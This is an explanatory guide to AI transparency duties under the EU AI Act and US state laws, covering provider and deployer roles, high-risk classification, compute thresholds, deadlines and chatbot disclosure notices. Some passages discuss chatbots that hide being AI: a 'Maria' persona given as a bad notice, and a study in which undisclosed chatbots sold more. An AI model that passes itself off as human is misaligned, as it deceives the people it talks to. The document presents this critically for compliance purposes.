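# Transparency requirements for AI systems: disclosure, documentation, reporting and assurance

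## What transparency requirements ask for, and of whom

Transparency requirements for AI oblige the organisations behind AI systems to provide information about them. The four kinds of duty are telling people, documenting, reporting to authorities and giving assurance. The European Union has put most of its rules in a single statute, the AI Act, which it adopted in June 2024 and amended in July 2026. In the United States, the main laws come from individual states, while the United Kingdom relies on general law, official guidance and published records of the AI that public bodies use.

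One example introduces most of the vocabulary. A software firm builds a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool runs on another company's language model. The firm sells the tool to a supermarket chain, which uses the rankings to decide whom to interview.

### Who owes the duties

The software firm is a provider. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into use under its own name, whether or not anyone pays. A retailer that commissions a chatbot from a contractor and launches it under its own brand is therefore the provider, even though it wrote no code.

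The supermarket chain is a deployer, meaning a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own use is both a provider and a deployer, and has the duties of each.

The language model is a general-purpose model, meaning that it can do many tasks and other firms can build it into many systems. Its developer is also a provider, with separate duties that apply to the model rather than the hiring tool.

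The tool itself is a high-risk system, so it faces the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. The Act identifies high-risk systems through lists of uses and products, not through a definition in Article 3. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, includes CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring among its examples. The high-risk duties are law, but the July amendment, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones them.

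### Four kinds of duty

Telling people means notifying anyone who encounters the system or its output. For example, a customer who opens a chat window on a bank's website should learn that software is answering. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes this as a general duty on providers, unless the AI is obvious to the user. Similarly, synthetic images, sound, video and text must carry a mark, and deployers of emotion recognition systems must inform the people whose faces or voices the systems analyze, as Smuha notes in her introduction to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

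Documentation is a written record of a system for people who may later need to check it or build on it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary set of measures that companies can use to show they comply with the Act. Companies that sign it fill in a form on the model's training process, computing resources and energy use. They must also keep every earlier version of the form for ten years after the model goes on the market (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026, *Global AI Governance Overview*). High-risk systems need a fuller file, called the technical documentation.

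Reporting to authorities starts with an event. If an AI system that controls traffic signals fails and someone dies, the provider has a serious incident to report. Serious harm to health, property or the environment also qualifies, as does serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights qualifies too, so a hiring tool that unlawfully marks down women could produce a serious incident even when it runs as its engineers intended.

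Giving assurance means producing evidence that a system or organisation meets stated criteria. Before selling its tool, the software firm must complete a conformity assessment, in which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. An outside body assesses some systems, but providers assess their own hiring tools.

### Five audiences

| Audience | In the hiring case | What they have to decide |
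|---|---|---|
| Users | The recruiter who reads the ranking | How far to rely on a score, and when to overrule it |
| People affected by decisions | The rejected applicant | Whether to contest the rejection |
| Firms that build on a model | The software firm, as a customer of the language model's developer | Whether the model suits the task, and what to test before sale |
| Regulators | The market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems | Whether the tool complies, and what to order if it does not |
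| The public | Journalists, researchers, future applicants | Whether employers should use such tools at all, and on what terms |

*A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2020), based on IBM researchers' experience documenting nearly two dozen models, recommends against giving every reader the same document. An internal validator may want details of data cleaning and bias metrics, a business owner wants to know whether the model is meeting the need it was bought for, and a regulator wants a report against established practice. Before anyone drafts a template, the method calls for interviews to learn what each reader does now, what they will decide on the basis of the document, and how much data science they know.

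A glossary and a good summary would help with differences in readers' expertise, but confidentiality is harder to deal with. A company that sells fraud detection can show a regulator how its system works, but publishing the same pages would teach fraudsters how to evade it. The code of practice deals with this by giving different readers different access. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gets the model documentation on request. Firms building on the model get the documentation meant for them within 14 days of asking. The public may get some of the documentation, a summary of it or nothing, but a summary of the training content must be public.

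The provider's documents also cannot explain why a particular applicant was rejected, because the provider writes them before selling the system. The Act therefore gives the applicant a separate right against the deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask for an explanation if a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers the impact adverse. This right does not cover systems for critical infrastructure.

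Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a single document, the model card, to record a model's uses, test results and limits in one to two pages. They listed seven kinds of reader, including affected individuals who might use a card to pursue remedies. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected, and the timing problem alone suggests that this concern is right.

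### What transparency is not

Official texts use the word "transparency" loosely. The Act's preamble, for example, treats explainability as part of it. Anyone who has to comply will find it useful to distinguish three things.

Transparency, in the narrow sense, means that information reaches someone. The applicant learns that software ranked her, and the supermarket learns what data the provider tested it on. Explainability means that someone can say why the tool gave her 34 points out of 100. A company can publish every number inside a model and still be unable to explain the score, and the European Commission concedes that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a particular decision. Article 86 requires an explanation only of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A deployer can usually give one without examining the inside of the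 model, provided it kept track of how its staff used the score.

Assurance is about whether the information is true. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a standard account of where a dataset came from and what it is for, but stated that this account was not intended to verify or prove the dataset's composition. Complete documentation can still describe a system inaccurately, so somebody has to check it. It matters who does, because a supplier that picks its own metrics and test conditions can pick flattering ones.

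### From voluntary formats to legal duties

The datasheet was the first of three formats that appeared between March and October 2018. Gebru and colleagues took the idea from electronics, where even a simple capacitor comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. Theirs is a list of questions for whoever assembles a dataset, including why they made it, who paid for it, whether the people in it consented, and who will maintain it. In trials at two large American technology companies, product teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections. Outside lawyers then had them replace questions that asked directly about legal compliance with factual ones. Anyone designing a compliance questionnaire now could use both methods.

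IBM's *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) followed in August. It proposed documenting the finished service rather than its parts, because one service may combine many models, and safe components can form an unsafe system. The proposal borrowed from the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard, often based on its own tests. Suppliers would issue a new version whenever the service changed, and could add test results but never remove them.

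Model cards came out in October. Their distinctive requirement was that developers report results by group, and by combinations such as age and sex together. The template also has a section on training data, with a warning that developers may not be able to fill it in.

Gebru and colleagues opposed automating the documentation because they wanted the people who build datasets to stop and think, while IBM hoped to automate nearly all of it.

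Arnold and colleagues also predicted that FactSheets would start out voluntary, that pressure from customers and peers would make them a de facto requirement, as happened with Energy Star efficiency labels on appliances, and that third-party certification might follow where the stakes were highest. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before FactSheets had become a de facto requirement, and legislators added general-purpose models later, once generative AI had spread. While the Act was still being negotiated, *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) used model cards and data cards to structure the reporting that the draft would require.

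The Act resembles a model card in some ways, but some of the likeness probably has a common source, since conformity assessment comes from older European product-safety law and IBM also based its template on product regulation. The larger change is that developers have less say over what to leave out. In 2018 a developer could skip the section on training data, but the Act now obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of that data. The voluntary formats remain in use, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still advises organisations to refuse any training dataset that arrives without a datasheet.

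### The argument for compulsory disclosure

The case for requiring disclosure assumes that developers know things about their systems that others do not, that disclosure narrows this gap, and that someone able to act then uses the information. If any of these assumptions is false, the requirement creates paperwork without achieving its purpose.

There is little dispute that sellers of AI services know more about them than buyers do. Arnold and colleagues point out that many business customers lack the expertise to compare these services. They cite the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad will pay only an average price, driving out the better sellers. But developers may not know about their products' flaws either. Mitchell and colleagues note that biased errors in face recognition and similar products came to light only after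 the products were in use and the people they failed had complained. A useful disclosure rule therefore has to require developers to test their systems as well as report the results, because they cannot disclose what they never measured.

Whether disclosure narrows the gap between what developers and buyers know depends on its form. Gebru and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial programs that guess gender from photographs. The programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men and wrong up to 33% of the time on darker-skinned women. Suppose a test set of 1,000 faces includes 50 darker-skinned women, and a program gets 33% of those wrong and 1% of the rest. It makes about 26 mistakes in all, so the developer can truthfully advertise 97.4% accuracy without disclosing that the program fails on about a third of darker-skinned women.

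Developers also disclose unevenly when disclosure is voluntary. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that documentation for public datasets was most complete on uses and motivation and least complete on collection and processing, which outsiders are least able to reconstruct. This is the best evidence for requiring disclosure rather than encouraging it, though it shows only whether fields were filled in, not whether the entries were candid. Arnold and colleagues made a fair point on the other side, that outside checks against immature requirements can hold an industry back without making anything safer.

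The premise about use is the weakest. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of some 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. So some readers respond, but they are developers choosing a model, and an applicant has no such choice. Disclosure is valuable to her because it helps her challenge a decision or seek compensation. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) says an explanation is often the prerequisite for claiming compensation or going to court. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people without insight into a decision cannot challenge it.

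Ananny and Crawford (2016), in *Seeing without knowing*, argue that people can look at a system without understanding it or being able to hold anyone to account for it. Several of the ten limitations they list apply directly to disclosure law. Exposure has no effect on an organisation that can tolerate the embarrassment. A company can hide the one important page among hundreds of others. The description of a system that keeps learning goes out of date. Engineers with complete access to an image-recognition product have failed to find the source of its racist errors, so it is hard to expect more from an outsider with a summary. A duty to publish also moves the work of oversight onto individuals, who have neither the time nor the training.

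Defenders of disclosure usually accept most of this and reply that disclosure is necessary but not sufficient. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue more specifically that algorithms become accountable only when there is a critical audience, meaning people interested and competent enough to question what they read. They observe that guidelines on the proper use of models go back to at least 1990 but did not prevent the modelling mistakes that forced the British government to cancel a rail franchise award in 2012.

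How well the reply works depends on who receives the information. A market surveillance authority can order a provider to correct its system, and an applicant who receives an explanation can sue, so both have at least a formal way to act on what they learn. The objection mostly stands for a model card on a website, which has no designated reader and which no one has a duty to respond to.

Part of Ananny and Crawford's argument applies even where the reader has power. They want scrutiny to cover the whole arrangement of software, staff and institutions, not only the software. An inspector could read every page of the hiring tool's file, find nothing wrong, and never learn that the supermarket's recruiters open only the first ten names.

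## Working out which duties apply to a system

To work out its duties, an organisation can list its AI systems, identify its role for each one, classify how each is used, identify which jurisdictions apply, and then look up when the duties take effect. The dates come last because they depend on the other answers. The EU, for instance, has set different dates for a chatbot and for a tool that ranks job applicants.

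The software firm from the hiring example, here called Brackenfold, can serve as a test case. It is a fictional company with 90 employees in Leeds. Its ranking tool, Shortlist, runs on an American developer's language model, which Brackenfold trained further on 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of old CVs and job adverts. Brackenfold began selling Shortlist in the EU in March 2025. Its customers include a supermarket chain in Ireland and a clothing retailer in Chicago that also has shops in Dublin. Since May 2025, Brackenfold has also run a chatbot under its own name that answers candidates' questions about vacancies. It also uses Shortlist to fill its own jobs in Leeds.

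### Listing the systems

The list should have one row per use, not one per piece of software. Brackenfold's list has three rows: selling Shortlist, using Shortlist on its own applicants, and running the chatbot. Each row should record who built the system, whose name is on it, which model it runs on, where people use the output, when the system first went on the market and when its design last changed. Whether a duty applies at all can depend on those two dates.

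Each row also needs the system's intended purpose. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's digest of recent changes, notes that intended purpose covers what is said in instructions for use, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. A sales slide that promises to "find your best candidates" could therefore undo a careful disclaimer in the manual.

The systems most likely to be missing are AI features in software the organisation bought for another reason, and general assistants that staff use for tasks nobody approved.

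### Provider or deployer

Brackenfold is the provider of Shortlist and the chatbot because it offers both under its own name. It is also a deployer when it ranks its own applicants. The Irish supermarket chain is a deployer too, but it can become a provider without writing any software. *Article 25*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, sets out the rules for when this happens.

Rebranding is the easiest way to take on a provider's duties by accident. The chain does so if it puts its logo on Shortlist and calls it TalentFinder. The article allows a contract to allocate those duties differently, so the chain should settle the matter with Brackenfold before rebranding.

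The chain also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies Shortlist and the tool remains high-risk. A change is substantial if the original provider did not foresee it in the conformity assessment and it affects the tool's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Retraining Shortlist on the chain's own hiring records would probably be substantial, since it could change how the tool treats women or older applicants. Raising the interview cut-off from 60 to 70 points probably would not be.

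The line between substantial and other modifications is hard to define more precisely until the Commission issues its guidance. *Article 96* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* (European Office of Cyprus) lists them among the planned documents. Meanwhile, Brackenfold can describe in its conformity assessment the adjustments it expects customers to make, because a change that the provider has foreseen and assessed is not substantial.

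Repurposing concerns systems that were not originally high-risk. Suppose a recruiter at the chain pastes 200 CVs into a general office assistant and asks for the best ten. If the chain adopts this as its method of shortlisting, it gives the assistant a high-risk purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

In all these cases the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system, but it must give the new provider sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

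That exception could leave the supermarket chain having to produce full technical documentation for a system it cannot see inside, with no right to the developer's help. Mayer Brown reports that, under the Commission's draft guidance, a system is itself high-risk if its provider markets it for broad use without excluding high-risk uses. A cautious supplier of general assistants will therefore exclude those uses in its terms, and the same exclusion frees it from having to help.

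Brackenfold is in a stronger position with its own supplier, because the provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its models or components must agree in writing on the information, access and assistance the provider needs. Firms that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

### Classifying the use

The first question is whether the Act bans the system, since documentation cannot make a banned system lawful. If it does not, the main question is whether the system is high-risk.

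An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is by serving as a safety component in a regulated product that needs outside assessment, such as a medical device. The July 2026 amendment, in the text on the Council of the EU's website, narrowed this category by excluding software that only improves convenience or performance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The second is by being intended for a listed use, such as recruitment.

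In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines with worked examples. Tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates are high-risk, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. For other recruitment tools, small differences in design can change the classification. Mayer Brown reports that a tool could be exempt if it writes a job description from qualifications a person has chosen, but would be high-risk if it generates the qualifications itself. A tool that checks adverts for discriminatory wording would not be high-risk.

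Article 6(3) makes an exception for systems on the list that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work. Pointing a recruiter to relevant data can be preparatory, but giving a specific recommendation or evaluation is not. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that even if a person makes the final decision, a tool may still be high-risk if its output heavily influences which candidates advance. The exception also does not cover systems that profile people, meaning that they evaluate or predict something about a person from personal data. Shortlist does this, so it is high-risk.

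A provider that relies on the exception must record before sale why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which condition exempts it and why it does no profiling, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) sets out. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. The July amendment shortened the registration entry but kept both duties.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The classification of ranking tools still looks secure, but a company that sells a job-description generator should date its assessment and revisit it whenever the Commission changes the guidelines.

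Brackenfold's chatbot is not high-risk while it only answers questions. It falls under Article 50, which covers telling people when AI is being used and marking AI-generated content. If a product manager adds five screening questions and the chatbot forwards only the candidates who answer well, it becomes part of the selection process and is high-risk.

### Compute thresholds for models

General-purpose models are classified separately, largely by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative threshold of 10^23 operations for a general-purpose model, together with an ability to generate language, images or audio. Mayer Brown gave that figure as current in July 2026.

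The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A model with such capabilities is classified as having systemic risk, and its provider has further duties. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which incorporates the July amendment, keeps the same threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

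California's law covers AI models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Every developer of a model above this threshold must publish a transparency report, and developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year have additional duties.

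A common way to estimate training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token of training text, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust itself. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

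This is nearly ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold and 4% below California's threshold. If the developer then spends 5 × 10^24 operations on further training, the total rises to 1.01 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. The extra training was about 5% of the original run, so a developer needs a running total that includes everything after the main run. The formula is too rough to show which side of a threshold a model falls on when the margin is 4%, so a developer this close should count the operations it actually used. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, the estimate should include only the active ones.

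The Act does not determine who is responsible when one firm modifies another's general-purpose model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm becomes the provider of the modified model if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model above, that threshold is 3.2 × 10^25 operations.

A firm that does not know the original model's training compute, and cannot estimate it, must use a lower threshold. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives the substitutes as a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. An outside firm that used 5 × 10^24 operations to modify the example model would be far below the real threshold but above the substitute of 3.3 × 10^24. Asking the developer for the figure before any heavy fine-tuning could avoid this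 problem. A firm that crosses the threshold has duties only for its own modification, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*.

Brackenfold is far below the threshold. If its supplier's model has 400 billion parameters, training on 50 million tokens took about 1.2 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/280 of even the lower substitute.

These thresholds may change. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite pressure from experts and governments. The Commission can change that threshold through secondary legislation, and it can rewrite the 10^23 criterion and the one-third test, which exist only in its guidelines. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend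 updates to the legislature. A developer near any of these thresholds should check the current text before each release.

### Finding the jurisdictions

The EU AI Act can apply to companies based outside the EU. Under the rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, the Act covers providers that place systems or models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and deployers based in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers based elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU.

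Brackenfold sells to an Irish customer, so the Act covers it as a provider even though it is in Leeds. The Act does not cover it as a deployer when it ranks applicants for jobs in Leeds. If the Chicago retailer's head office runs Shortlist and sends the ranking to a shop manager in Dublin, who decides whom to interview, the output is used in the EU, so the retailer has a deployer's duties. If head office makes the decision and only tells the manager whom to expect, a lawyer could argue either way about whether the output is used in the EU.

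The Act's wording adds a further doubt. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024), written before the text was final, notes that the article refers to output "used" in the EU, while the preamble refers to output "intended to be used" there. If the retailer ranks applicants for Chicago jobs only, and a manager forwards the list to Dublin on his own initiative, the article's wording would cover the retailer but the preamble's would not. A preamble helps courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles, so a careful company will plan for the wider reading.

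In the United States, Brackenfold has to check the law state by state, and sometimes city by city. Illinois requires employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring, and New York City requires a bias audit as well as notice. Both duties fall on the employer, but Brackenfold can still expect the retailer to ask for test results and a description of the tool. For its own hiring in Leeds, Brackenfold has to check UK data protection and equality law.

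### Reading off the dates

Summaries of the EU rules written before July 2026 give the wrong start date for the duties on high-risk systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. It moved the start date for listed uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI in regulated products.

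Missing technical standards were one of the main reasons the duties were postponed. The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. Further delays to the standards may not postpone the duties again. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Commission had proposed tying the start to the readiness of standards, but the Council and Parliament insisted on fixed dates.

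The amendment gave much less relief on Article 50. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, it deferred only the marking of AI-generated content, and only for systems on the market before 2 August 2026. That deferral ended on 2 December 2026.

| Date | Place | What starts to apply |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2023 | New York City | Enforcement of bias audits and notices for automated hiring tools |
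| 2 February 2025 | EU | First bans, and measures to support staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | EU | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 1 September 2025 | China | Labels and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content |
| 1 January 2026 | California | Frontier-model transparency law; separate law on disclosing training data |
| 1 January 2026 | Illinois | Notice when employers use AI in employment decisions |
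| 22 January 2026 | South Korea | AI Basic Act, including notices and labels for generative AI |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Article 50 duties; Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | Marking of content from older systems; bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 1 January 2027 | New York State | RAISE Act, on frontier models |
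| 2 August 2027 | EU | Duties for general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | EU | High-risk duties for listed uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | EU | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | EU | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

Colorado postponed its law on high-risk AI systems from February to June 2026, and California postponed its law on marking AI content from January to August 2026. A company with customers in either state should read the current statute rather than an old summary. The US Congress has considered proposals for frontier models but has so far passed none. Japan's 2025 AI law carries no fines and is mainly a framework for government policy.

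The EU's high-risk dates also come with an exemption for older systems. If a provider lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Brackenfold has sold Shortlist since March 2025, so in principle it could sell the same version to new customers in 2029. But it will struggle to avoid changing the design, because developers retire language models, and moving Shortlist to a new one could well count as a significant change.

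The exemption is only temporary for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes that deadline as covering any type of AI system for public authorities, but the regulation applies it only to high-risk ones.

### Brackenfold's duties

The ranking tool is the riskier product, but in December 2026 it is the chatbot that needs attention.

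| Activity | Role | Main transparency duties | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the chatbot | Provider | Tell candidates that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Running the chatbot | Provider | Mark its text as AI-generated in a form software can read, unless an exception applies | Since 2 December 2026 |
| Selling Shortlist in the EU | Provider of a high-risk system | Technical documentation, instructions for customers, conformity assessment, registration, incident reports | From 2 December 2027, subject to the exemption for unchanged designs |
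| Building Shortlist on another firm's model | Provider of a high-risk system | Written agreement with the supplier on information and access | As for Shortlist |
| Training that model further | Below the one-third threshold | None as a model provider | Not applicable |
| Ranking its own applicants in Leeds | Deployer outside the EU | None under the Act; UK general law applies | Now |

Brackenfold should recheck the table whenever it enters a new country, lets a customer rebrand Shortlist, changes the underlying model or gives the chatbot a new task. The sales team will usually hear of these changes before the lawyers, so someone in sales should be responsible for reporting them.

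## Telling people they are dealing with AI

Since 2 August 2026, Brackenfold's chatbot has had to tell candidates that they are dealing with AI. Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires this but does not prescribe the wording. Most of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, but they are written for supervisory authorities as well as companies.

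### Which systems need a notice

A system has to pass four tests before the duty applies.

| Test | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| It is an AI system | A chatbot that runs on a language model | A traditional out-of-office email |
| Its provider intends it to interact | A system that takes a question and responds to it, even once | A spam filter, or a door that opens for a recognised face |
| The interaction is direct | A voice assistant on a helpline | A helpline worker who reads AI suggestions and then answers the caller herself |
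| The other party is a human being | Customers, but also staff and professional users | Software that exchanges data only with other software |

The chatbot passes all four tests. Shortlist, the ranking tool, probably does not, because the applicant never exchanges anything with it and the recruiter only sees its output. Article 50(1) therefore entitles a candidate to a notice when she asks the chatbot about parking, but probably not when Shortlist ranks her 40th. For the ranking, she has to rely on other articles, which start to apply later.

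Directness is the hardest test to apply when staff supervise the AI. Suppose a Brackenfold employee approves each of the chatbot's replies before it goes out. The Commission accepts that no notice is needed if people properly review the replies and send them as the main party to the conversation. A notice is still needed if they are only able to step in. The Commission sets no minimum review time, but an employee who approves 300 replies an hour spends 12 seconds on each, and Brackenfold would struggle to show that this is a proper review.

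### Timing, wording and reminders

Article 50(5) requires that people get the information by the time they first interact with the system. The Commission reads this as requiring a notice at least once at the start of each session, and separately for each new person. If two candidates use the same library computer, both need the notice, so Brackenfold should tie it to the session rather than to the device. The provider stays responsible for the notice no matter who later uses the system. If Brackenfold licenses the chatbot to customers, it should not give them a setting that turns the notice off.

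The notice has to tell people explicitly that they are not dealing with a human. One of the Commission's own examples is "You are interacting with an AI system". On the phone, the system can say the equivalent at the start of the call. Several common methods are not enough on their own:

- a statement in the terms and conditions, in a web address or in the manual
- a watermark or metadata that only software can read, although this may satisfy the separate duty to mark AI-generated content
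- a vague word such as "assistant", or a human-like character
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI"
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs"
- a tone or other sound without words

Visitors cannot tell from a general statement that a website uses AI whether they are chatting with AI or a person. The statement could be true of a website where AI runs the search box and a person answers the chat.

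Whether a notice is accessible depends on who is likely to use the system, not only on the users the provider had in mind. A supermarket's careers chatbot, for example, needs a notice that a child can understand, because sixteen-year-olds apply for weekend jobs. Providers must follow existing accessibility standards where they apply, such as the EU directives on public-sector websites and on the accessibility of products and services, but Article 50 does not add a standard of its own. The notice should be real text, because a screen reader may skip a small "AI" icon.

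One prominent notice is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, including long conversations with children or people in distress, AI companions that users may become attached to, and advice on money, health, insurance or law. It also wants providers to avoid "banner blindness", where people see so many notices that they stop reading them. A reminder after every message would probably cause this.

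In every setting, the system must disclose that it is AI when someone asks or seems confused about what they are talking to. If a candidate types "Thanks, it's nice to talk to a real person", the chatbot must correct her, even if she saw a notice five minutes earlier.

### A bad notice and a good one

Here is a bad notice, which appears beside a photograph of a smiling woman:

> Hi, I'm Maria from the Brackenfold careers team! Ask me anything about our jobs. By continuing you accept our terms of use, which explain how we use smart technology.

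The name, the photograph and the word "team" all suggest a human, and "smart technology" could mean many things. The only disclosure is in a document that few candidates will open.

A better version is:

> You are chatting with an AI system, not a person. It answers questions about jobs at Brackenfold and can make mistakes. To reach a recruiter, choose "Contact a person".

The first sentence meets the legal requirement. The others are optional, but they tell the candidate how far to rely on the answers and what to do if the answers don't help. Brackenfold should also keep the words "AI system" visible beside the box where candidates type, for anyone who scrolls past the greeting.

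### When the AI is obvious

A provider can omit the notice if a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a standard taken from EU consumer law, would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. The Commission reads this exception narrowly and expects the provider to demonstrate that such a person would have almost no doubt.

Suppose Brackenfold replaces Maria with a cartoon robot called JobBot. Most adults would guess that JobBot is AI. But the careers page is open to everyone, including children and people who know little about AI, and the Commission says providers cannot rely on the exception where such people may use the system and find this less obvious. The Commission's position is arguably stricter than the Act, which refers to a reasonably observant person, and a court might be more lenient. Brackenfold would still gain very little by relying on the exception,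 since a notice takes one sentence.

The Commission gives a coding assistant sold only to professional developers as an example of a case where it is obvious that people are dealing with AI. If the assistant can also post comments on public software projects, the developer who gave it the task knows it is an AI, but a volunteer who reads its comment and replies may not. The provider may still have to notify the volunteer even if it doesn't have to notify the developer, so it has to assess obviousness separately for each group of people who interact with the system.

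There is also an exception for systems that the law authorises to detect or investigate crime, such as an AI undercover agent, but it does not cover a police chatbot that the public uses to report crimes.

### AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks such as booking, buying or negotiating, and may contact people its user has never met. The Commission expects an agent to disclose that it is AI and who it is acting for. If Brackenfold built an agent to arrange interviews for the Irish supermarket chain, its emails could open with "I am an AI system arranging interviews for [chain's name]". If they named only Brackenfold, candidates would be unsure who was offering the job.

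The agent also has to identify itself to the person instructing it at each new interaction and at key steps, such as asking for authorisation or reporting results. This applies even when it relies on the output of other agents.

Providers often cannot predict whom an agent will contact. An agent told to book a table for six might fill in one restaurant's online form and telephone another. The Commission's solution is to build disclosure into the agent's architecture, so that it identifies itself as AI whenever it is reasonably likely to interact with a human. Since any agent could falsely claim to represent a supermarket, the Commission also points to digital identity wallets, which can hold credentials that others can verify.

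The duty to name the person behind the agent has a weaker legal basis than the rest, because Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with AI. The duty is also awkward for people who want to stay anonymous, such as a house buyer asking about prices. Most businesses will want their agents to name them anyway, because few people will do business with an unidentified machine.

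### How notices change behaviour

Companies have a commercial reason to make these notices easy to miss. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial company received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. The chatbot sold as well as proficient workers when it did not disclose that it was a chatbot, but purchase rates fell by more than 79.7% when it disclosed this before the conversation. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

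The effect was weaker among customers with more experience of AI, so it may well be smaller now that chatbots are common, but the incentive remains. If Brackenfold's product team tested ten notices and kept the one after which the most candidates carried on chatting, it might choose the notice that the fewest people saw. A better test would be to ask a sample of candidates afterwards whether they had been talking to a person or to AI.

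Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found across thirteen experiments that people who disclosed using AI in their work were trusted less than those who did not. Students' trust in an instructor who used AI for grading, for example, fell by 16%. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when people disclosed it themselves. The experiments tested trust in people who use AI, not trust in chatbots, so they are only indirect evidence about Article 50(1), but they suggest that a company that expects to be found out would lose less trust by disclosing its use of AI.

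Neither study measured whether disclosure helped people rely on AI to the right extent, which is one of the main purposes of disclosure. Whether a fall in trust is good depends on how often the chatbot is right.

### Notices to people whom AI assesses

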